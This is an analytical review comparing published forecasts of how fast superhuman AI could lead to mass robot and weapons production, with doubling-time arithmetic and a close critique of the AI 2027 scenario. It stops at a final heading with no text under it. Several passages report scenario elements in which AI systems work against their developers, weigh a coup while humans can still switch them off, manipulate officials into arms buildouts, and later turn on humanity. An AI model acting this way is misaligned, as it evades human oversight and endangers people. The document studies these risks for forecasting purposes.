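# How Long From Superhuman AI to Robot Armies and New Weapons? Comparing the Forecasts

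## What is being forecast, and how to compare the forecasts

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that does nearly all cognitive work, including research, engineering, planning and persuasion, better than the best humans. No such system exists yet, but the leading AI companies are trying to build one. It would begin as software in data centres, and could write, calculate, advise governments and break into computer networks almost at once. It would need machines to dig a trench or assemble a drone, and somebody would first have to make them. The buildout lag is the time from a stated AI milestone to a stated number of robots or weapons in use. Published forecasts of this lag range from months to decades.

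Most of these forecasts rely on two feedback loops. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better systems act as a larger research workforce, which then produces better systems. This is already beginning. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

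Nobody has yet settled whether the loop would keep speeding itself up. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, to measure the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each round of progress comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, the acceleration dies away. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, partly because researchers need computing power for experiments and a shortage could hold up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a roughly even chance that a software loop would accelerate progress. Forecasts of the buildout mostly assume an AI milestone and predict what follows.

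In an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, which build still more. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from the Oxford institute Forethought, sets out the idea. The system reproduces as a whole, with factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself.

Forethought expects this loop to start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly. Office and research tasks leave documents and recordings that an AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather and the tasks vary more. Robot technology also improves more slowly. Forethought guesses that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. And a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies immediately, while a company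 that has perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better software and more chips could together support 25 times as many AI instances of the same ability each year. By comparison, Forethought says the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

How long the gap between the two explosions would be is less clear. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, could operate robots, since it could do every other remote job. Human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so in Binder's view the obstacle has been a lack of cheap, competent control rather than hardware. If he is right, the gap after AGI is mostly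 the time it takes to build the machines, and an industrial explosion doesn't require superintelligence. The evidence on control is still thin, because today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much simpler than building a power station.

### From the milestone to a fielded force

Getting from the milestone to a working force takes seven steps: design, prototyping and testing, building or converting factories, securing parts, production, delivery and operation. Superhuman AI would speed up some of these steps much more than others.

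Design is nearly all thought, so superhuman AI would probably shorten it the most. Engineers then have to build a prototype, run it until something breaks and revise the design, and their pace depends on workshops, test ranges and how long parts such as bearings take to wear out. Forethought expects some technological progress to wait for the industrial explosion, because the experiments need physical infrastructure. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, including the time that experiments take, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation.

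New factories have a start-up delay, during which they produce nothing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate this delay at six to nine months for a new plant in China if funding is unlimited, and at two years or more in most Western countries. Manufacturers can convert an American car plant in six to ten months. A shortage of a single component can then stop the line. For humanoid robots, the component most likely to do so is the precision reducer, the gearing between a motor and a joint. Production begins only after the start-up delay, and grows as manufacturers add lines and workers.

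Robots and missiles still have to be deployed after they are built. Soldiers call this step fielding when it involves a weapon, which means getting it to the units that will use it, with the spares and training to operate it. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario of the coming years, the Pentagon adopts AI slowly in 2026 because of its bureaucracy and procurement process. By 2028, governments in the scenario waive the red tape inside special economic zones.

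The steps overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their lengths. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could train most factory workers during construction. Finished robots can also help build the next factory. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this feedback out because it would matter only once many capable robots were at work, but Forethought's estimate depends on it.

Friction is anything other than a lack of intelligence that slows the buildout, from missing gears to planning law. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by a member of the scenario's team, describes superintelligences in data centres in an otherwise unchanged world. They would lack money, government support and factories. The writer expects them to get all three quickly, but is sceptical of how fast the scenario moves after that.

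### Where the clock starts and where it stops

A forecast of one year and a forecast of four can both be right if they are for different milestones. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, for example, Todd asks how soon converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year, which is a different question from when the number of robots will double.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between |
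|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A fictional company deploys an AI far beyond the best human researchers (November 2027) | Factories make a million robots a month (end of 2028) | About 13 months |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand for robots surges (end of 2027) | Factories make humanoids at a rate of 5–10 million a year (end of 2030) | 3 years |
| Todd | Robots can do many human physical jobs | Factories make about a billion robots a year | Perhaps under 5 years |
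| Forethought | AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies | The stock of robots has doubled | About 1 year |
| Binder | AGI arrives | Electricity output has doubled | About 4 years |

The forecasts' starting events could be years apart. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that models the economy industry by industry, also gives about four years for a doubling of energy output, but it counts from full automation of labour. If automating all physical work took five years after AGI, its predicted date would be five years later than Binder's, even though both forecasts give four years.

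The stopping points cause as much confusion. A production rate is how many robots factories make per month or year, while a stock is how many exist. If factories reached a million robots a month and stayed there, they would take more than eight years to build a stock of 100 million. If the rate doubled every year from that point, they would take a little under three.

Forecasts of robot numbers also depend on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, and that most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. If all of these count, factories passed a million robots a month some time ago. A forecast of millions of robots means little unless it is clear whether they can do a builder's job or only clean floors.

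Putting the forecasts in the same terms narrows some disagreements and clarifies others. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is 12 million a year, not far above the 5–10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière, in their Epoch AI study, find plausible for the end of 2030. They consider more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. The two forecasts therefore reach similar production, but *AI 2027* gets there in about 13 months and the Epoch AI study in three years. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and engineers throughout, while *AI 2027* puts a superintelligence in charge of the building sites. Most of the gap depends on how much faster superhuman management can build and supply a factory.

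### The doubling formula

For anything that grows by reproducing itself, a short formula gives the lag:

time = start-up delay + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting stock)

The doubling time is how long the stock takes to double. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting stock is the number of doublings needed. For example, if a country had 1 million capable robots and wanted 100 million, it would need log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. That would take about 6.6 years at one doubling a year, or about 20 months at one doubling every three months, plus the start-up delay in both cases.

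With a start-up delay of one year, changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Change to the invented case | Total time |
|---|---|
| None: 1 million to 100 million, doubling yearly, one-year delay | 7.6 years |
| Delay cut to six months | 7.1 years |
| Target halved to 50 million | 6.6 years |
| Starting stock raised to 10 million | 4.3 years |
| Doubling time cut to six months | 4.3 years |
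| Doubling time cut to three months | 2.7 years |

The doubling time matters most, because it multiplies everything except the delay. Here, halving it saves as much time as starting with ten times as many robots. The size of the first investment matters much less. In a simplified calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors who put 13% of national output into a self-reproducing robot sector double the economy in about five years, while investors who put in 0.1% do so in about twelve.

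Delays matter more when growth is faster. A six-month wait for a factory matters little if the doubling time is a year, but if the doubling time is three months, a two-year wait for a Western plant is longer than the whole climb from 1 million to 100 million. A forecast of very fast doubling therefore needs an especially careful estimate of the months before the first machine comes off the line.

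The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but real growth could speed up or slow down. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, as makers learned to build robots more cheaply. If the growth rate doubled after every third doubling in the number of robots, the 6.6 years in the invented case would fall to about 4.7. Binder expects the first doubling to be slower than later ones, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. For electricity output, Binder expects the first doubling to take four years and the second to take two.

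Converting car factories could raise humanoid robot production much faster than doubling output each year. Todd notes that annual doubling would take 17 years to go from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion. But the world already makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80. He estimates that even if half the industrial capacity were lost in the switch, car plants could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. His estimate treats weight as a fair measure of difficulty. This is optimistic, because a robot hand is mostly joints and is harder to make than a car body, which is mostly pressed steel. Todd acknowledges that sensors or some other input could run short and that the switch could take much longer.

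### Why the length of the lag matters

The doubling time also determines how large an advantage a head start gives. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival. With the same lead, it would produce 256 times as much if the doubling time were three months, and only about 1.6 times as much if it were three years.

Governments might act on such forecasts before any factory exists. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. In the Astral Codex Ten post's scenario, China is three months behind the United States and considers attacking American data centres. If factory output doubles every year, a three-month lead gives only about a fifth more output, hardly enough to settle a war. The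 fear makes more sense if output doubles much faster, or if the advantage lies in something like cyber-attack, which needs no new factories. A longer lag between superhuman AI and robot armies would give rivals more time to catch up or negotiate, but also more time to consider striking half-built plants.

Within a country, the lag determines how long rulers need people. Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder expects this dependence to weaken as machines take over both roles. The lag similarly affects how long an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend would need people. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster buildout would make a takeover possible sooner. In *AI 2027*, the AI could attempt a coup at the end of 2027 but judges it too risky, because people could probably still switch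 it off. Its successor turns against people in 2030, after robots have taken over most of industry.

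## AI 2027 and its million robots a month

*AI 2027* is the only forecast compared so far that presents the buildout as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote it with three colleagues and published it in April 2025. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act as the governments and companies in a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

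The story has two endings, which split in October 2027, when a committee overseeing the fictional company OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Both endings lead to mass production of robots within about a year.

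| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 inside the company | The President hands most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials | American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable |
| February 2028 | | Safer-3 outdoes top experts at nearly every cognitive task; both countries announce special economic zones; OpenBrain starts buying car plants |
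| April 2028 | | Safer-4 far exceeds the best humans in every field |
| May 2028 | | The zones are running and a small robot army exists |
| Mid-2028 | The public and the armed forces get Agent-5; special economic zones follow | Projected date for a million robots a month; in July the two powers agree a treaty |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million new robots a month | Numbers of robots and factories are still growing exponentially |
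| 2029 | Both powers have large new arsenals, then sign a deal; zones spread around the world | Robots become commonplace |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean | |

In the race ending, Agent-5 decides against a coup and spends its first half-year winning over officials one at a time. By mid-2028 it has convinced American commanders that China is building dangerous new weapons, and it promises that within a few months it could build an arsenal to resist them. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Each government then sets up its zones, with an AI as central planner.

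Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost office jobs to AI take well-paid work there. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of building a factory, using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity produces weapons and consumer goods, but most of it is used to build more capacity. AI 2027 gives no exact date for the zones, but they come after a passage set in mid-2028. The factories therefore seem to go from nothing to a million robots a month in about six months, and politics accounts for the rest of the 13-month lag.

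The slowdown ending moves even faster. In February 2028 the President decides to race China, and OpenBrain immediately begins converting factories. The company is worth $10 trillion, so a fraction of one percent of its shares would pay for them. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* has OpenBrain buying a tenth of the car plants, which might yield 100,000 robots a month. Forecasters in the story then project a million a month by the middle of the year, four or five months after the start. The story never shows the factories reaching that rate.

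Safer-3, the less capable AI, reaches mass production about six months earlier than Agent-5. Safer-3 is better than human experts, while Agent-5 is already far beyond any human genius at AI research, its speciality. The two endings differ in when a government gives permission. After that, both take about half a year or less, which is shorter than the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière, in their Epoch AI study, allow for converting a single American car plant under human management.

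By May 2028 the slowdown ending has a robot army "much smaller than human armies". This fits the production figures. If output rose steadily from zero at the end of February to a million a month at the end of June, factories would have made about 1.1 million robots by the end of May. Most robots in the story go to factories and building sites. If a quarter went to the armed forces, they would have fewer than 300,000, including missiles and small drones, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces.

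### What the million includes

In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the million a month is the total for all the new kinds of robot. The story lists humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Many of the machines cannot move around and are closer to machine tools, such as new metal 3D printers.

How hard the target is depends heavily on the mix of robots. Going by figures from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, a million humanoids a month would be more than 800 times the world's rate in 2025. A million fixed industrial robots a month would be about 24 times current worldwide sales, which the consultancy Deloitte puts at roughly 500,000 a year, flat since 2021. (MERICS reports that China alone made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, presumably on a broader definition.) Self-driving vehicles would be easier still. American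 plants already make a million cars a month, and fitting all of them with sensors and a computer would meet the target without any humanoids.

AI 2027's robots are far more capable than self-driving cars, a million of which would contribute little to a robot army or a self-building economy. By May 2028 the new models match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, and one of them can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. According to MERICS, humanoids in Chinese factories are still only about half as efficient as human workers.

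### From car plants to robot plants

The estimate of 100,000 robots from a tenth of the car plants assumes that a plant can make one robot for every car it used to make. By weight, this is very cautious. By Todd's figures for the weights of a car and a humanoid, the same plants handle enough material for about 1.9 million humanoids a month. By that measure, OpenBrain could reach a million a month with just over half of the factories it buys.

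Weight is a poor guide to how much of a car plant a robot maker could reuse. The buildings, grid connection, loading docks and trained workforce would be useful, but the paint shop and the giant presses that stamp body panels mostly would not. Car plants also don't make the gearing for a humanoid's joints. If each humanoid needed 25 gearsets, making 100,000 humanoids a month would take 2.5 million gearsets a month, and making a million would take 25 million. Gearset supply could therefore limit output to well below what the assembly lines could handle.

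AI 2027 doesn't explain the step from 100,000 to a million. OpenBrain could convert every car plant in the country, but that would end car production there. It could make ten light robots for every car a line used to make, which is possible by weight but difficult because of the joints. Or most of the million could be machine tools and vehicles from other manufacturers. This last reading best fits the footnote about all kinds of robot, and it would mean fewer than a million robot soldiers or builders.

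Robots building robots cannot explain the step either. Going from 100,000 to a million requires 3.3 doublings, or more than three years at the one-year doubling time that AI 2027 gives for its robot economy. In the scenario, it takes at most five months, or one doubling every six weeks. Nearly all of the first million a month must therefore come from taking over existing factories staffed by human workers, before the industrial explosion proper begins.

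The scenario's events in 2028 thus depend on how fast factories can be converted. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the Second World War, when car makers switched to planes and tanks, and assume that conversion goes about five times faster. They call this a reasonable guess that accounts for bottlenecks, but add that they are very uncertain. A conversion takes six to ten months today, so a fivefold speed-up would cut it to roughly five to nine weeks. That would just fit the scenario, in which OpenBrain starts in February and the zones are running in May.

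They attribute the fivefold figure to better management. Almost a million superintelligences would direct the work at every level. One could be on a video call with each worker, explaining which piece goes where, while others phoned every supplier and tracked every delivery. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with a data centre that, according to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Elon Musk's company built in about a tenth of the usual time. They argue that if one unusually driven manager can save that much time, a workforce of far better managers should also be able to save a lot. They take Huang's claim "with a massive grain of salt", and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

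Building projects lose time when a part arrives late, one crew waits for another, or somebody installs a machine wrongly and has to start again. A superintelligence could remove a lot of this delay through better management, but that would not make concrete set faster. For conversion to go five times faster, at least 80% of the usual time has to be delay that good management can remove, leaving at most 20% for physical work. If only half of the time were removable, even perfect management would at most double the speed.

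The data centre is weak evidence on this point. Its builders installed computers that suppliers already made in volume, whereas a robot plant in early 2028 would be making a product that nobody had made before, with parts that suppliers had not yet tooled up to produce. Huang also had a commercial interest in the story, because Nvidia was one of the suppliers. The example does show that the usual schedule for a large project can contain a lot of slack, but not how much slack there would be in the supply of bearings and gears.

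### How fast the robot economy grows afterwards

Once the factories are running, *AI 2027* estimates that the robot economy would double in about a year if it relied only on its own output, and faster while it can buy from the human economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland support the one-year figure by comparing the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They estimate the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the Shanghai factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less, because a tall building needs stronger supports.

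By these figures, the factory produces its own weight in cars in under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude more cautiously that a fully robotic economy directed by superintelligent AI could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year.

The comparison covers only the last stage of production. Steel arrives at the plant as coils and batteries arrive as cells, and the weight excludes the mills, mines, chemical works and power stations needed to make them. An economy that reproduces itself has to copy all of these too. If they weigh four times as much as the car plant, the whole chain would weigh about 3 million tons and need two years to make its own weight. It would also have to make presses, buildings and furnaces, whereas a car plant makes cars. So the calculation is better evidence that a one-year doubling is physically conceivable than that it is likely.

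The more extreme comparisons in the note on doubling times come from biology. Some plant and insect populations double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that robots might one day resemble a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Living things show that matter can copy itself this quickly, but they are very little evidence of how long even a very clever designer would need to build industrial machines that do so. Kokotajlo and Lifland place these speeds at some unspecified later stage.

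Trade is a better argument for the early years. At first the robot economy can buy steel, motors, lorries and electricity from the far larger human economy, and strip it for equipment. In the doubling formula, this is like starting with a much larger stock. The benefit fades as the robot economy's needs outgrow what the human economy can sell it. By then, the new factories are supposed to have made enough mining equipment and solar panels. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superintelligences to have found new deposits, strip-mined the seabed with robots and invented better ways to refine ore. They don't estimate how long it takes to open a mine, so their answer depends on the same confidence in superhuman speed as the rest of the scenario.

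The overall growth in the story comes to an acceleration of "about 1.5 orders of magnitude" over a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the starting point is today's world economy, which doubles about every 20 years. One order of magnitude would mean doubling in two years, and two would mean doubling in 0.2 years. In between:

20 years ÷ 10^1.5 = 20 ÷ 31.6 ≈ 0.63 years

The doubling time is between seven and eight months, which means the economy would roughly triple every year. This is consistent with a robot economy that would double in a year by itself and grows somewhat faster through trade.

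It is much harder to reconcile with the world the story describes in early 2030. If output starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every 7.6 months, factories would be making a little over 3 million a month by the end of January 2030, and would have made about 25 million robots in between. With 1,000 square metres of factory floor and solar panels per robot, they would occupy about 25,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Belgium. In the story, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by then. To cover even 1% of the ocean at the same area per robot, output would have to double about every five weeks from the start of 2029.

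AI 2027 therefore has two growth rates. The million robots a month and the one-year doubling time describe 2028. The events of 2030 require growth closer to that of insects and algae, which arguments about converting car plants cannot support. Finding the first rate plausible is no particular reason to accept the second.

The one-year figure also has less independent support than it seems to. Kokotajlo and Lifland refer readers to Forethought's discussion of the industrial explosion and say they basically agree with it. When both forecasts give about a year, they are partly the same estimate.

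### Named and missing bottlenecks

In *AI 2027*, designing the new robots takes very little time, and then "the bottleneck is physical". Workers have to buy and assemble equipment, then make and move the machines. Money and labour are plentiful, and the special economic zones remove red tape, but only for robots and factories. New medicines still have to go through the American drug regulator, which the story treats as excruciatingly slow.

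The design work also needs real-world experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland think superintelligent designers would need much less of it than human engineers do, partly because they would have excellent simulations. They also assume that by 2027 several technology companies, such as Tesla, have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them, which would supply more data on physical tasks than anyone has had. This looks optimistic. According to MERICS, the humanoids that Chinese firms made in 2025 went mainly to training centres, laboratories, logistics and manufacturing. Output is rising sharply, but to produce a large fleet by the end of 2027, several more years of growth would have to happen in two.

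Other steps get little or no attention:

- **Components.** The AIs in the story ring every supplier and track every part. This would find a gearset sitting in a warehouse, but a supplier who is already running at full capacity has to install more machines before it can deliver more gears.
- **Qualifying the line.** After workers install the equipment, engineers run trial batches, measure how many units fail and adjust the machines until the failures are rare. The footnote on conversion stops at putting each piece in the right place.
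- **Power.** The scenario has figures for the electricity that AI data centres use, 33 gigawatts in the United States in 2026, and none for the factories. A converted car plant already has a grid connection, so this matters less for the first million robots than for the new plants that follow.
- **Weapons testing.** The slowdown ending goes from the first robot designs in February to an army of drones and missiles in May. No weapon fails a test in the story, and nobody spends any time on testing.
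- **Sustainment.** Armies need spare parts, batteries, fuel and people or machines to do the repairs. The new robots also depend on large AIs in data centres for most of their intelligence. Without an internet connection they fall back on smaller models that can manage only simple jobs, which would be a serious weakness against an enemy who jams radio signals.

Kokotajlo and Lifland might reply that their fivefold figure covers these steps, since they say it allows for bottlenecks. But it is a single number for the whole process, so readers can't tell how much time they allow for each step. Better planning would greatly shorten the search for parts and probably somewhat reduce the time needed to qualify a production line, but it would do much less to speed up physical tests, such as a missile's flight tests.

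The Astral Codex Ten post distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. The first, such as a shortage of computing power, slows the improvement of AI itself. The second, such as the time it takes to build factories or satisfy regulators, slows AI's effect on the economy. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the first, arguing that smarter researchers make better use of the same computers. If that is right, superintelligence has to deal with the second kind all at once. The scenario's claim that its AIs do this in half a year has much less research behind it.

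Some of the military effects depend less on factories. AI 2027 lists five possible weapons, and three of them are Agent-5 itself, used for intelligence analysis, command, and espionage. These need data centres and access to military networks. Only the undersea drones that hunt submarines and the small swarming attack drones need a production line, and a few thousand undersea drones might be enough.

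### How sure they were, and what they have said since

Kokotajlo and Lifland present the robot figures as uncertain. They compare estimating them to asking the inventors of the steam engine when the first modern car factory would exist and how quickly it would produce its own weight in cars. They say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. They researched AI progress during 2027 far more closely than the factories, but they think even that could be up to about five times slower or faster than they forecast.

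AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent managers would convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. If they were no faster, conversion in the slowdown ending would take 20 to 25 months instead of four or five, and production would reach a million robots a month between late 2029 and early 2030. In the race ending, conversion would take two and a half years instead of six months. Production would then reach a million a month at the end of 2030, several months after the AI in the story turns on humanity.

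The scenario's dates are also earlier than its writers expected. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They added a note to the website in November 2025 because readers had missed the difference.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since revised its forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened and found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on a standard software-engineering test were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on course.

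In the story, the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the project moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. If the buildout lag stayed at 13 months, factories would reach a million robots a month in the second half of 2031. The calculation uses the project's newer model, which leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up hardware research. The project notes that including it would shorten its forecast.

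Later updates have instead shortened the forecast. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models could complete longer programming tasks than the three forecasters had expected, and the forecasters now thought that the length of those tasks was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecast slightly again and added two ways of estimating the same milestone, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from the revenue of AI companies.

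In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. But he put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

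These revisions all move the start of the clock. The evidence behind them is about software: programming tests, the length of tasks, computing power and revenue. None of the predictions that the project graded was about robots, because the scenario's robots do not appear until 2028. The robot figures on the website are the same as in the original, including the million a month, the fivefold conversion and the one-year doubling. However, the PDF has almost a million superhuman AI researchers at work in April 2028, while the website has almost half a million. The footnote on conversion still has almost a million superintelligences running the factories. Even half a million would be several for every large factory in the country, so the difference hardly affects the argument.

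A different start date could still change the lag. If superintelligence came in the early 2030s, there would be more robot factories, more component suppliers and more data from robots at work, so the buildout would probably go faster than in the story. A 2027 start, which the project's latest title suggests, would build on an industry that made a little over a thousand humanoids a month in 2025.

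## Other written scenarios, from a few years to decades

*AI 2027* allows 13 months between its superhuman AI and the production of a million robots a month. Other writers put the same milestones in a different order, and their dates for large forces of drones or robots range from 2028 to 2035. Their factory calculations are mostly less extensive than those in *AI 2027*, so the most useful comparison is of the assumptions each writer has to make.

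### An advantage of a few months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued before *AI 2027* was published that superintelligence would soon settle a military contest. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he finds it plausible that AGI, meaning AI that could do any remote job, will arrive by 2027, and he expects vastly superhuman AI about a year later. He thinks superintelligence would then give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", mainly by speeding up every branch of science and technology.

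AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of the essays with page references, describes a path from software to military force. In this scenario, automated researchers make a century of discoveries in a decade. A "robot revolution" follows, with machines taking over physical as well as cognitive work. A lead of even a few months could then be overwhelming.

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual speed, so a six-month lead would equal about five ordinary years. Five years of better designs would matter a great deal in software and electronics, and much less in tanks or ships, which armed forces keep for decades. The leader would also have to manufacture the new weapons before its rival had the same designs. A lead of months would therefore win a war only if factories could produce weapons nearly as fast as researchers designed them, or if the decisive weapon needed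 few factories.

Aschenbrenner expects an intense industrial mobilisation to power data centres, in which American electricity production grows by tens of percent. He also expects governments to take charge. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will become America's most important national defence project.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the claims in Aschenbrenner's essays that had dates attached, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response the essays expected. A military buildout depends on politics at least as much as on computing, because a government has to order the weapons. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General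 Intelligence* adds that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

### Robots that have to learn first

A scenario posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025 follows events year by year to 2040. Most of the delay comes before robots work well. Around 2030, its AIs are far better than people at mathematics and programming, but only about as good at long projects whose success is hard to measure. Humans still make the strategic decisions.

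In this scenario, robots must learn movement from data collected by fleets of robots working in many different homes and factories. Simulation helps, but not enough to replace the fleets. AI advice and AI-written software roughly double the pace of robotics, and the remaining obstacles are physical and legal. In 2029 OpenAI sells several hundred thousand household robots but delivers only about 15,000. By late 2031 it is shipping a million a year, roughly half of the household market.

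After that, capacity grows about fourfold a year. Makers ship 40 million humanoids in 2033, which do the work of 80 million people because they work longer hours. At that growth rate, makers would have shipped about 10 million in 2032, close to the pace of a million a month that *AI 2027* projects for the end of 2028.

This "slow" scenario has faster growth than *AI 2027*. Its output quadruples every year, or doubles every six months, while the robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles every seven or eight months. By the late 2030s, the robot workforce in the LessWrong scenario doubles in a little over four months. The scenario reaches large numbers of robots later because the robots become competent later and the first production runs are tiny.

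Weapons follow a similar timetable. Superhuman engineering AIs design a defence against intercontinental missiles around 2030, and it is fully operational by 2034. By then the American armed forces can field hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers. Pentagon work on nanotechnology and other exotic physics is still some years from producing anything powerful. Going from design to a working force therefore takes about four years, and longer for weapons that depend on new science.

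Laws hold back civilian robots more than military ones. In 2033 Congress bars robot makers from selling services directly to consumers and reserves that business for licensed local owners, who can borrow from the government to buy robots. Defence and mining are exempt. Energy and land also run short, which the writer blames mostly on regulation.

Some readers thought even this too slow, and asked why AI progress seemed to stall around 2030. The writer answered that AIs keep improving AI at great speed, but sometimes need expensive experiments, and that by then a lack of raw intelligence was holding back hardly anything. One reader expected a robot economy that grows like grass within a year or two. The two sides agree on how intelligent the AIs are, but disagree on how much that intelligence would help a factory.

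### A billion robots before superintelligence

In most of these forecasts, superhuman AI arrives in a world with few robots. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), a scenario by a member of the *AI 2027* team, the robots come first. Robot software improves sharply in 2028, when cheap simulated worlds supply the missing training data. By early 2032 China has 200 million robots and makes 100 million a year, at about $2,000 each. The United States has 40 million, at about $10,000 each. Most can do low-skilled manual work, much of it in construction.

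AI takes over all coding at the leading companies only in January 2033, and the story then branches. In the fast branch, an American company has a superintelligence by the end of that summer. It reshapes the world within months, though the scenario gives no production figures for this. In the slow branch, AI needs to learn from deployment, which favours the country with more robots and users. China trains its superintelligence in June 2035 and gives it control of nearly a billion robots. Robots, drones and computing power then double every month. The AI also builds an air defence that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders.

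The lag after superintelligence is under six months, but only because most of the buildout has already happened. In the doubling formula, the starting stock is enormous. The scenario's plausibility therefore depends on the years before 2035, which require very fast growth. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024. To reach 100 million robots a year by early 2032, production would have to double about every eleven months for seven and a half years while the price fell by 90%. That output is ten times Denain and Rivière's highest plausible figure for the world's humanoids at the end of 2030, although romeo counts other kinds of robot too.

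Monthly doubling is even harder to accept. In five months, it would turn a billion robots into 32 billion. If each weighed 80 kilograms, like a humanoid, together they would weigh about 2.5 billion tonnes, more than the world's annual steel output. The story attributes this growth to new mining techniques, materials science and "physics breakthroughs", but doesn't describe them.

The writer says the scenario took three Sundays to write and that the robot plot was "mostly based on vibes" about realistic video generation. The writer now thinks that other sources of training data are more likely, including people who wear cameras while doing manual tasks, and that China's lead in robot numbers would be between fourfold and tenfold.

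### Drones in 2028, humanoid factories in 2029

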